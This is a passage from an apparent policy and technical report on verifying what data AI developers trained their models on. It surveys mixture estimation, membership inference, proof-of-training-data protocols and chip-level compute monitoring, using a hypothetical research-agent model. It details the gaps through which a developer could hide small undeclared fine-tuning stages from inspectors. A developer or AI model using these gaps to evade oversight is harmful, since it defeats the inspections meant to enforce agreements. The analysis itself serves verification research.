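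Better defences could make this source of evidence less useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Developers who can no longer harvest Claude's answers may turn to models with public weights, such as Qwen3-32B, which Cai and colleagues used to generate some of their trajectories. A developer can run such a model on its own machines, so no outside company has a record of the questions.

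A rival model's outputs can also reach a developer who never queried it. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's transcripts in training Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Both MLExpert and the main Frontis-MA1 model started from a version of Qwen 3.6. If the accusation is true of that version, both inherited something from Claude's agentic work. Neither team's own provenance records would show this, because Alibaba would have used the transcripts before either team started its own training.

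## Estimating the mixture from the finished model

Inspectors may obtain a model without seeing its training data. Many developers publish their weights, and a government might demand or steal other developers' weights. Training leaves traces in a model's weights and in the text it generates, and several research teams have tried to infer the mixture from those traces. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of data mixing, call this "inverse data mixing" and list it among the field's exploratory directions.

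### Testing for a single document

Membership inference, the older technique, tests whether a particular document was in the training data. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it was trained on. It also gives a high probability to text that is easy to predict, so the better tests compare the model with a reference model that wasn't trained on the document.

Testing whether a model was trained on a particular document doesn't show what share of the corpus that type of document makes up. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 web pages and 1,000 experiment logs and finds that the model was trained on half of each. Half of the web might be trillions of tokens and half of the logs a few million, so she still wouldn't know the proportions.

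The tests are also unreliable for a document that appeared only once in a large model's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that one example in a huge corpus leaves a faint signal, and that near-copies make it unclear what counts as membership. A given web page may be absent from the training data even though most of its sentences appear there in other documents.

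Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the signal under unusually well-controlled conditions. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its order. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then re-ran the model's 50-billion-token mid-training stage with the chosen documents swapped in. The institute's own run, which used otherwise identical data, served as a nearly perfect reference.

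For documents the model saw once, the test scored a member (a document in the training data) higher than a non-member 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it flagged only 3.8% of members, so a flag was 3.8 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. If one candidate document in 100 was in the training data, about 96% of the flags would be wrong. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source caught 31.4% of members, but tests without a reference model did little better than guessing.

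Repetition and pooling made detection much easier. For scientific papers, the test began to detect most members somewhere between four and eight exposures. By pooling 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues would have an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need 14 pairs if the reference model had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if it was the checkpoint published before the stage began. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent work has turned to whole datasets because the signal from single documents shrinks as models and corpora grow.

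The experiment also made arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted easier for the model to predict, by 0.042 nats per token, or about 4% in probability. Being in the training data added only 0.023 nats to a paper's own score. Training on some papers had evidently taught the model about papers in general. This effect can mislead anyone testing whether one document was in the training data, but an inspector interested in the data's subject matter would want to measure it.

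### How LLMSurgeon works

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole mixture from text that the model writes. It assumes that a model left to write freely produces each kind of text about as often as it learned to, and that its code looks like real code and its encyclopedia articles like real ones. The method has four steps.

1. Take 5,000 documents from each of $K$ known categories and train a small classifier on them.
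2. Run the classifier on other documents whose categories are known, and record its typical mistakes in a table $C$. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the average probability it gives to category $j$ when the document really belongs to category $i$.
3. Give the target model neutral prompts, which don't steer it towards any subject, and average the classifier's output over everything it writes. Call the result $\bar{p}$.
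4. Find the mixture $\hat{\pi}$ that would best explain this average, given the known mistakes:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \lVert C^\top \pi - \bar{p} \rVert^2, \qquad \pi_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \pi_k = 1.$$

Take an invented case with two categories, web text and code. On real web text the classifier gives code an average probability of 5%, and on real code it gives 80%. If it averages 35% code over the model's output, the code share $\pi$ has to satisfy

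$$0.05\,(1-\pi) + 0.80\,\pi = 0.35,$$

which gives $\pi = 0.40$. The raw average had understated the code by five points. An inspector with the corpus would make the same correction to a classifier's count, but here the documents come from the model.

The correction adds little accuracy on general models. For OLMo-1B, it raised the score from 92.8% to 94.5%, so most of the accuracy came from having a good classifier.

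### What a 94% score hides

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight models with published mixtures. Their main measure is overlap accuracy,

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\alpha_k - \hat{\pi}_k|,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the true share of category $k$. It equals 100% for a perfect estimate.

| Categories | Models | Overlap accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 broad sources | OLMo-1B, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-65B | 94–95% |
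| 6 broad sources | Amber-13B | 79% |
| 17 sources | GPT-Neo-2.7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-12B | 62–66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder-15.5B | 30% |

With six categories, methods that count membership flags did far worse than LLMSurgeon, and the best of them scored 48% on OLMo-1B. LLMSurgeon's advantage was smaller with more categories. On GPT-Neo, it scored 62% and the best competing method scored 59%.

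The high scores for six categories are less impressive than they look, because web text dominates these corpora. Guessing that OLMo-1B's data was 100% web text, without examining the model, would score 81.1%. The same guess for OLMo-2 would score 95.5%, which is higher than the method's score. The following table gives each true share and then the estimate.

| Model | Web | Code | arXiv papers | Stack Exchange | Overlap accuracy | Score for guessing "all web" |
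| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 81.1% → 84.0% | 13.4% → 12.9% | 2.30% → 0.09% | 2.90% → 0.08% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 81.6% → 81.6% | 4.5% → 8.3% | 2.49% → 0.07% | 2.49% → 0.06% | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 95.5% → 85.0% | 2.1% → 7.1% | 0.50% → 0.19% | 0.30% → 2.94% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| OLMo-3 | 76.9% → 75.4% | 7.1% → 12.4% | 0.82% → 0.09% | 2.60% → 0.40% | 86.4% | 76.9% |

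The method understated the share of scientific papers in OLMo-1B's training data by a factor of about 25, yet its estimate still scored 94.5% on overlap accuracy. Such errors barely change the score, because missing a category completely lowers it by at most that category's share of the data. Missing MLExpert's specialised trajectories in a corpus of 36 trillion tokens would lower the score by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

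An inspector couldn't correct these estimates by multiplying them all by 25, because the errors varied between models and categories. The estimated share of papers was 0.09% for both OLMo-1B and OLMo-3, although the true share was nearly three times as high in OLMo-1B as in OLMo-3. For Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the estimate was far too low for three of the models and ten times too high for OLMo-2. Even for code, a large category, the estimate for OLMo-2 was more than three times the true share.

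The results for single programming languages were worse. StarCoder's training data was 13% Java, but the method estimated none. It put Python at 27% when the true share was 9%. An inspector who used the estimated Python share as a ceiling for machine-learning code would have set the ceiling about three times too high.

### Why small and similar categories fail

In the two-category example, suppose the true code share is only 0.1%, and the classifier gives code a 5.5% probability on the model's web text instead of the 5% it gave on real web text. The average is then 5.57%, which the correction turns into an estimate of 0.77%, nearly eight times the true share. If the probability on the model's web text is 4.5%, the equation gives a negative share, which the method rounds up to zero. The same half-point discrepancy would hardly matter if the true share were 40%.

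In one experiment, Luo and colleagues did add a known component. They trained small GPT-2 models on about 12 billion tokens each, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the text replaced by toxic material. The estimated toxic shares were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which are in the right order but two to three points too high. There was no comparison model without toxic text, so an estimate of 2% might mean a little toxic text or none. The smallest toxic portion was also 600 million tokens, about twice the size of MLExpert's specialised set, and the method could detect it because the rest of the corpus was tiny.

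Similar categories cause a different failure. LLaMA's training data included both Common Crawl, a general archive of the web, and C4, a filtered version of it. When the researchers treated the two as separate categories, accuracy fell from 95% to 42% on LLaMA-7B and from 94% to 20% on OLMo-1B. If a classifier gives category A an average probability of 52% on documents from A and 48% on documents from B, the correction divides by the difference, 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the average becomes an error of 25 points in the estimate.

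Records of agents fixing ordinary software share much of their form and vocabulary with records of agents debugging training runs, though the two would be easier to tell apart than C4 and Common Crawl. An inspector could merge them into one category, as the researchers did with the two web sources, but she would be measuring agent data in general, which many commercial developers have.

She would also have to define every category beforehand and find examples of each, because the method can't detect a category she hasn't listed. If she hadn't listed a laboratory's private experiment logs, for example, they would be counted under whichever category they most resembled.

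Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Explanatory prompts gave 92% accuracy on Amber-13B, compared with 79% for neutral prompts, but only 23% on OLMo-1B. Luo and colleagues could see which style worked best because they knew the true mixtures, but an inspector would have to choose one without knowing them.

Finally, they warn that heavy post-training, such as fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning, can shift a model's output away from its original mixture. A chat model given a neutral opening tends to reply like an assistant, whatever its pretraining text was like. Nearly every commercial model has had such training, so this caveat applies to most models an inspectorate would care about. Methods that read probabilities may be less affected. After Banaei and colleagues put their model and the reference through the full official post-training, 89% of the average effect of having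 seen a document remained.

### Reading the change in weights

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal et al., 2026) addresses a narrower problem that is closer to how developers specialise a model. It assumes the inspector has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and wants to know what data mixture produced the change.

They begin by drawing a line between the two sets of weights and marking 15 points along it,

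$$\tilde{\theta}_t = (1-a_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + a_t\,\theta_{\text{ref}},$$

with $a_t$ rising from near 0 to near 1. These points stand in for the real course of training, which developers rarely publish. At each point they take sample documents from every category and calculate how one training step on each document would move the weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient for document $i$ and $v_t = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \tilde{\theta}_t$ is the direction still to travel, the document's score is

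$$m_{i,t} = \frac{\langle -g_i, v_t \rangle}{\lVert v_t \rVert}.$$

Suppose a toy model has two weights and the remaining direction is $(3, 4)$. A document that would push the weights by $(1, 2)$ scores $(3 + 8)/5 = 2.2$, and one that would push them by $(2, -1)$ scores $(6 - 4)/5 = 0.4$. Fine-tuning moved the weights much as the first document would, so similar documents were probably common in the data.

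The researchers average the scores within each category and convert the averages to shares, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network that has learned the conversion from models fine-tuned on known mixtures. They tested both methods on GPT-2 and on BERT, another early language model, using 40 different mixtures for each of four datasets. The table gives the average error in a category's share.

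| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random mixture | 20.4 points | 20.4 points |
| Equal shares for every category | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Counting membership flags | 6.3 points | 14.1 points |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 8.6 points | 12.7 points |
| WARP with the trained network | 4.6 points | 10.4 points |

At best, WARP's error is about a quarter lower than the membership method's. (The paper's text gives reductions of 35% and 30%, but its table gives 27% and 26%.) With the fixed formula, WARP does worse than the membership method on BERT. The GPT-2 result is only a third better than assuming all categories are equal, which requires no access to the model.

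The experiments were also very small. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, and the categories were the labels of standard text-classification datasets, such as news topics or the number of stars in a review. Huang and colleagues leave large language models to future work, and they ask whether a straight line is still a reasonable approximation when training passes through stages with different objectives. One example would be a research agent that goes from mid-training to fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

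WARP also needs labelled samples from the source that supplied the fine-tuning data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) relax this requirement by searching a large public corpus for documents that would change the base model's weights in the same direction as the fine-tuning did. On a news classification task, a model trained on the documents they found reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the true data. An inspector using this method would get a set of public documents similar to the fine-tuning data. If many of them were tutorials on running training experiments, she would have reason to investigate further, but not proof that the developer had used anything unusual.

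### Traces in the tokenizer

Developers often publish a model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and it also contains information about data. Most large models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a body of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore ranks the pairs by how common they were in that text.

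Hayase and colleagues showed in 2024 that this ranking constrains the mixture. In an invented example, the pair "th" occurs 30 times per thousand pairs in prose and 6 times in code, while two consecutive spaces occur once in prose and 50 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the spaces first, the share of code $\alpha$ must satisfy

$$50\alpha + 1(1-\alpha) \ge 6\alpha + 30(1-\alpha),$$

so $\alpha$ is at least 40%. Each further merge adds constraints of this kind, and together they can narrow the estimate considerably.

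In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested that method in August and proposed another. A token's number in the vocabulary reflects when it was merged, and they found that frequency falls as this number rises, in much the same way across languages and subjects. They fitted the relationship on known text, used it to estimate the frequency of every token in an unknown corpus, and added up the estimates by category. On an even mixture of four languages, the average relative error was about 3%, compared with 9.1% for the 2024 method.

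They also tried both methods on the published tokenizer of SmolLM, a small open model. Its training text was 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic text and 1.6% Python. The new method's error was about 6%, compared with 9.1% for the old one. This is a rare check on a real tokenizer, but the researchers knew the three components and chose similar public corpora to represent them. For ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek, they had the vocabularies but no published corpora to compare the estimates with.

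Even a good estimate would describe the text used to build the tokenizer. Zhang, Ren and colleagues note that this text may differ from the pretraining corpus, though it does reflect the developer's choices. Timing is a greater problem for an inspector, because developers settle the vocabulary before they train the model. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B share one vocabulary, so it can't reveal differences between their training data. A team that fine-tunes a Qwen model on machine-learning trajectories would normally keep Qwen's tokenizer unchanged.

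### Traces in the token embeddings

Later data does leave traces in the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each token. Training changes a token's embedding when the token appears, so the embedding's magnitude can indicate how often the token appeared in training. In November, Zhang, Tong and colleagues applied this to four open models, taking unused vocabulary entries as examples of tokens that never appeared. In all four, exactly 13 single-byte tokens had embeddings that looked untrained, and these tokens represent the 13 byte values that can't occur in valid text.

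The method is much better at detecting tokens that never appeared in training than at measuring how often the others appeared. In Qwen3.8-27B, the typical length rose only from 0.78 to 1.11 while token frequency rose about 30,000-fold, and it fell again for the most common tokens. For the rarer bytes, the method's frequency estimate was within a factor of four of the researchers' estimate from public text, but in two of the other models it was 50 to 60 times too low. The researchers also had to assume a mixture to calculate the expected frequencies, and they couldn't separate pretraining from later stages.

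An untrained token could in principle show that a model was never trained on a certain kind of text. This is unlikely to work for experiment logs, because they consist mainly of ordinary English, numbers and code, whose tokens appear many times in every large model's training data.

### Looking for a few hundred million tokens

No estimate of the overall mixture comes close to detecting a component as small as MLExpert's specialised trajectories. LLMSurgeon's estimate of the share of scientific papers in OLMo-1B's training data was off by 2.2 percentage points, more than 2,000 times the share those trajectories would have in a 36-trillion-token corpus. Tokenizer-based methods can't detect data added after the vocabulary is fixed.

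An inspector has a better chance if she can isolate the stage in which the developer used the specialised data. Machine-learning records dominated MLExpert's specialised stage, so its purpose would be obvious even if her estimate of their share were off by ten percentage points. She might be able to isolate the stage with WARP if she had the weights from just before and just after it. With only the original Qwen model and the finished MLExpert, she would see the combined effect of all three training stages. If a developer scattered the same tokens through pretraining, the inspector would have no before-and-after weights to compare.

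Membership inference can detect much smaller amounts of data if the inspector already has some of the documents. Banaei and colleagues inserted 67 million tokens in total, about 17 parts per million of the text OLMo 2 1B had been trained on, and in principle a few dozen of those documents were enough to detect the collection. Single papers became detectable at around eight exposures, which is the number of passes MLExpert's training made over its specialised set. The size of the component is evidently not the main obstacle to detection, though these results come from one model with a billion weights and it is uncertain how well they carry over to a frontier model.

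An inspector could use this kind of test to find out whether a developer had trained on a public collection, such as the traces released with Frontis-MA1. She would need similar records that the model could not have seen, and a closely related reference model. If the developer had fine-tuned a public model, that public model might serve as the reference.

She could also try to use the side effect that Banaei and colleagues found with arXiv papers. She would commission new records of machine-learning experiments and check whether the suspect model beat a reference model at predicting them by a wider margin than it did on other technical text. None of these studies tested this on research trajectories. A positive result would also have innocent explanations, since training on papers, tutorials or a coding company's agent data can improve a model's predictions of experiment records. To tell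 whether the developer had used its own laboratory's logs, she would need some of those logs, which she could get only from the developer, an informant or a spy.

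## Whether the declared data is the data that was used

A developer could show inspectors a corpus with no AI research in it and train the model on different data. It could also train on the corpus it showed, then fine-tune the model on experiment logs without disclosing that stage. Either way, the model would have been trained on data that inspectors could not find by searching the declared files.

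Inspectors can catch a swapped corpus by connecting the declared data to particular model weights. To catch an undeclared training stage, they have to check whether any other training took place. Baker and colleagues divide verification in the same way. Inspectors check that the developer's declarations are accurate and that the declared work follows the rules. They also check that known data centres did no undeclared work and that there are no hidden data centres. A scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheating developer has to get past only one.

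### Tying data to weights

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a protocol that an honest developer should nearly always pass and a dishonest one should nearly always fail. Earlier "proof of learning" protocols were meant to let a developer show that it trained a model and therefore owns it. Those protocols need to defeat only cheats who use less computing power than the original training run, but a developer hiding a forbidden dataset might be willing to use more.

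An inspector could repeat the entire training run, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues instead ask the developer for a training record containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The inspector picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the data declared for that segment, and compares the resulting weights with the second.

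Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the declared weights at the start and end of segment $i$, and $\hat{W}_i$ the weights that the inspector's repeat produces. The error is

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)},$$

which is the disagreement between the two results divided by how far training moved the weights. If each version moved a distance of 10 and they ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. It is rarely exactly zero, because small random differences in how chips do arithmetic add up, so the inspector needs a tolerance.

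A record can pass this test and still be false if a developer can find harmless data that would have led to the same weights. To rule this out, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose the initial weights and the order of the data. Both must come from a random seed

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_a$ are the documents, $H$ is a hash function that turns any file into a short string, $\circ$ joins strings together, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the whole order.

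The developer therefore has to commit to every document before it knows what the weights will be when the model trains on that document. This makes it very hard to design data that pushes the weights towards a chosen result. The argument is informal, and Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics, not a provably secure protocol.

This defence only partly works for a model built on another developer's model. For MLExpert, an inspector could confirm that the starting weights matched Alibaba's published file and that a seed had set the order of the later training data, but Alibaba would have to supply the record of the original training.

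### What a model briefly remembers

Because re-running segments is expensive, Choi and colleagues also developed a cheap test that an inspector can apply to every segment. A model tends to predict a document unusually well just after training on it. They measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out documents} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where the held-out documents are ones the model never trains on. If the declared data really produced a checkpoint, $M$ should jump at that checkpoint for the documents in the segment just before it.

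They trained GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, in 18 segments of 491 million tokens each. For each segment, $M$ was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it and faded later. The effect also appeared in three Pythia models, whose developer publishes the order of their training data. It was clearer in the model with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million, where it became hard to see near the end of training. That is encouraging for large models, though a billion weights is still small.

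To test whether the declared order is the real one, the inspector can sample documents from a segment and count how many have a jump in $M$ above the median for the whole corpus. If the order were false, about half would. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of a count that high by chance is about 0.2%. She can also combine the evidence from many checkpoints.

The same jumps help to detect data that the developer declared but did not use. Suppose a fraction $\kappa$ of a segment's declared documents never entered training. Those documents should behave like held-out ones. Let $F_{\text{held-out}}$ be the share of held-out documents whose jump is below some low cut-off, and $F_{\text{declared}}$ the share of declared documents below it. Then

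$$F_{\text{declared}} \ge \kappa F_{\text{held-out}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa \le \frac{F_{\text{declared}}}{F_{\text{held-out}}}.$$

If 10% of held-out documents and 3% of declared documents are below the cut-off, the developer left out at most 30% of the segment. In GPT-2, with a 1% sample of the training data, this limit distinguished complete segments from ones with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing. Because it is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to re-run the segment, not proof of an omission.

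With samples of 1%, these tests cost about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Re-running segments costs extra.

### How small an addition the tests can find

The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the inspector doesn't have those documents to test. Choi and colleagues simulated adding undeclared data to one segment of GPT-2's training, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more from GitHub. The memory test detected neither addition. However, the weights moved unusually far during the altered segment, so an inspector would know where to look, and re-running the segment exposed the mismatch.

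The literature considers several other kinds of false declaration. The last two in the table come from Baker and colleagues.

| False declaration | Main checks |
| --- | --- |
| Checkpoints that no training produced | Memory test, re-running |
| Parts of different runs presented as one run | Size of the change in weights, memory of earlier data |
| Initial weights or data chosen to fit a false record | Seed computed from the data |
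| Declared data that the developer did not use | Limit on omissions, then re-running |
| Undeclared data added to a declared segment | Size of the change in weights, re-running |
| Training code that does not do what it appears to do | Review of the code, limits on its structure |
| Data that obscures the task it teaches | Statistical checks, tracing its origin, review by a trained model |

Even an accurate declaration may not show what a model learned from the data, because research on fine-tuning has found that examples that look harmless to reviewers can still change a model's behaviour.

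The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiments was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. That was 0.28% of all the tokens used to train GPT-2. MLExpert's specialised set is twelve times as large, at 302 million tokens, but would be only 0.00084% of a 36-trillion-token training run.

For 302 million added tokens to make up 5% of a segment in such a run, the developer would need to save a checkpoint every six billion tokens, or about 6,000 in all. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, the checkpoints would fill 12 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to restart training exactly. A frontier developer could probably afford that much storage. But if inspectors re-ran a random 1% of the segments, they would have a 1% chance of choosing the one with the added tokens. They would have to rely on an unusual change in the weights to find it, and Choi and colleagues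 tested that signal only on GPT-2.

They acknowledge that their defences would not detect a modest amount of data added to a few segments. They also list three other possible gaps: small direct changes to the weights, settings that differ from the declared ones, and combinations of deceptions.

### From segments to single updates

Later researchers have tried to make the record more detailed and harder to alter. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a scheme in which a scientist commits to the checkpoints before knowing which ones a colleague will test. At the end of each epoch, or pass through the data, the scientist combines the hashes of that epoch's checkpoints into one short string and publishes it. The scientist then keeps only the randomly drawn segments, and the colleague re-runs them. This saves storage, but for a language model trained on most of its data only once, the scientist would need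 to publish these strings more than once per epoch.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to the weights. Each entry contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The second fingerprint in each entry has to match the first fingerprint in the next, so an undeclared update can't be inserted between them. The system also replays a random sample of updates, 1% in the paper's experiments, to check that the declared data produced the recorded change.

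The fingerprint covers only part of the information in the weights, but Liu and Sharma prove that a change which leaves the fingerprint the same must affect many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect with a replay. They also optimised a model to evade the fingerprint, but it still detected every change large enough to meaningfully alter the model's outputs.

A replay of 1% of updates could catch amounts of data that matter here. Suppose a developer passed MLExpert's 302 million tokens through a model once, in undeclared updates of four million tokens each. That would take about 75 updates, and the chance of replaying at least one would be

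$$1 - 0.99^{75} \approx 53\%.$$

With eight passes, there would be about 600 updates, and the chance would be 99.8%. The update size is invented, but the example shows why checking many short steps is better than checking a few long segments.

Liu and Sharma report that their system catches additions that Choi and colleagues' method misses, but they compared it with the statistical tests, and Choi and colleagues had relied on re-running to catch additions. Liu and Sharma's system is still more thorough because it covers every update. However, its practical version relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machines, and it assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate that program. A company might accept this assumption for a public leaderboard, but rival governments probably wouldn't for a treaty.

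A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust. It proves cryptographically that a calculation was correct, and the inspector can check it without seeing the data or the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes such proofs for fine-tuning. In its scheme, the proof establishes which batches the developer used, and provenance records establish which datasets it is allowed to use.

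The obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a proof system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need up to 28 hours per update on the same hardware. *OVIG* (2026) also describes current proof systems as costly and difficult to deploy for routine large-model training. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic. Their 2026 paper, which Liu and Sharma cite, is titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

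| Method | Scale | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues' tests | 124 million weights for false records, 1 billion for the memory effect | About 1.3% of training computation, plus re-running |
| Liu and Sharma's update records | 2.02 billion weights on two graphics processors | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Zero-knowledge proof cited by Liu and Sharma | 10 million weights | Just under a second per update |

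Another approach is attestation, in which the hardware or the training service certifies what it ran. With *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings to a platform that runs the training. The platform signs hashes of the inputs and the finished model, and anyone can later check a file against the signed record. The record establishes which data the platform received, but not whether any training happened elsewhere.

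Attestation inside the chip could cover more of a developer's activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers having individual chips occasionally save and sign part of the model's weights. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that this would take one to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a guarantee processor, like the one Aarne and Petrie proposed, that could check hashes of the training data and support claims that certain operations did not take place. None of these works measures the cost of attesting a frontier training run.

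### Data that does not exist when training starts

Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The developer can't compute a seed from data the model hasn't generated yet. More fundamentally, the seed is useful because it forces the developer to fix each document before knowing which weights will process it, but in reinforcement learning the current weights write the documents.

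When data arrives in instalments, Choi and colleagues suggest using a new seed for each instalment, provided the instalment is large enough that the developer cannot search through its possible orders. This helps less when the training program averages a whole batch of attempts into one update, because the order within the batch then does not affect the weights. Mid-training causes a milder form of the problem, because a seed can randomise the order only within each stage.

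Liu and Sharma's system records each batch when the model trains on it, so it doesn't need the order of the data in advance. Replaying a training step can confirm that a batch produced a certain update, but not that the model wrote the batch. To verify that, an inspector would also have to load the model's weights from just before the batch was written, repeat a sample of the attempts with the recorded random numbers, and check that the text and scores match. Baker and colleagues think developers can control hardware randomness with little overhead when a model is only generating text. They also suggest making outputs depend on a value that the inspector supplies during the run, to show that the developer didn't prepare them beforehand.

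Web pages that an agent read during training would remain a gap. But inspectors can't ignore reinforcement learning, because models such as MLExpert get much of their ability from it.

### Training that nobody declared

A perfect proof for one set of weights does not show that the developer has no other weights. Shavit's monitoring scheme tries to detect undeclared weights by monitoring the chips. At random times, each chip would save a snapshot of the weights in its memory and store a hash that the developer can't alter. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explains every snapshot, which it couldn't do for a snapshot from an undeclared stage. The scheme also requires governments to track who owns each chip, so that developers can't keep some out of the sample.

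For very large runs, the number of inspections needed is manageable. Shavit estimated that about 232,000 chip inspections a year could catch runs of roughly $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in the world, with 90% probability and within 30 days of completion. He assumed a global stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, these inspections would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

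A small fine-tuning stage might leave no snapshot at all. Shavit takes an H100 to perform $10^{15}$ operations a second. At full speed, one chip could finish MLExpert's specialised stage in about 12 hours. At the snapshot rate he uses, one every ten days on average, the chance of even one snapshot in that time is

$$1 - e^{-0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 5\%.$$

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the stage takes 30 hours and the chance rises to about 12%. Inspectors would therefore probably find nothing even if they examined every chip in the world. Shavit says his scheme doesn't apply to small-scale training, and acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model could do substantial harm.

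One possible response is compute accounting, in which inspectors would measure how much computation a data centre could have done and subtract what its declared work required. If almost nothing is left over, the developer had no room for an undeclared stage. Accounting would also limit the computing power available for faking a training record, which would bring the problem closer to proof of learning, an easier problem.

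How large a margin is too large depends on how much compute a hidden training stage would take. The estimates below assume six operations per active weight per training token and an H100 running at 40% of full speed. The reinforcement learning row adds two operations per active weight for each token the model generates.

| Training | Operations | H100 chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLExpert's specialised stage, 3 billion active weights | $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 30 |
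| The same data and passes, 100 billion active weights | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on 32 billion generated tokens, 3 billion active weights | $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 530 |
| Pretraining on 36 trillion tokens, 100 billion active weights | $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 15 million |

The first three rows are rough, and the reinforcement learning figure is probably too low because chips tend to be less efficient at generating text. But even with a tenfold error, these stages would be tiny compared with pretraining. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could fine-tune the larger model in about an hour.

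Accounts for a large data centre are much less precise than this. Baker and colleagues discuss using the number of operations and the chips' efficiency to estimate how many chip-hours a declared run needed. In the pretraining example, an efficiency of 45% instead of 40% would reduce the requirement from 15 million to 13.3 million chip-hours. The difference of 1.7 million chip-hours would be enough to repeat the larger fine-tuning stage about 1,700 times. If inspectors assumed the higher efficiency and treated any excess as a violation, they would accuse honest developers whose code was slow.

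Measuring electricity use doesn't solve this problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a trusted power meter could not rule out, because the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers being processed, their format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. The paper's experiments used Nvidia A100 chips.

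Kimpson and colleagues found that the hidden work could equal at most 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (It can exceed 100% because some number formats run faster than the declared one.) Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. Both figures are upper bounds that an operator may not be able to reach in practice, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 41% without the extra restrictions.

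A limit of 5.9% would make it much harder to hide a large pretraining run. But over one day, 5.9% of the capacity of 1,000 A100s is enough to repeat MLExpert's specialised stage more than 30 times. In the pretraining example, fine-tuning the same model takes about 0.007% of the computation used for pretraining, and a hidden mid-training stage of 500 billion tokens would take 1.4%. Accounting would have to become hundreds of times more precise to rule out hidden fine-tuning, and it would still miss a few chips in an undeclared building.

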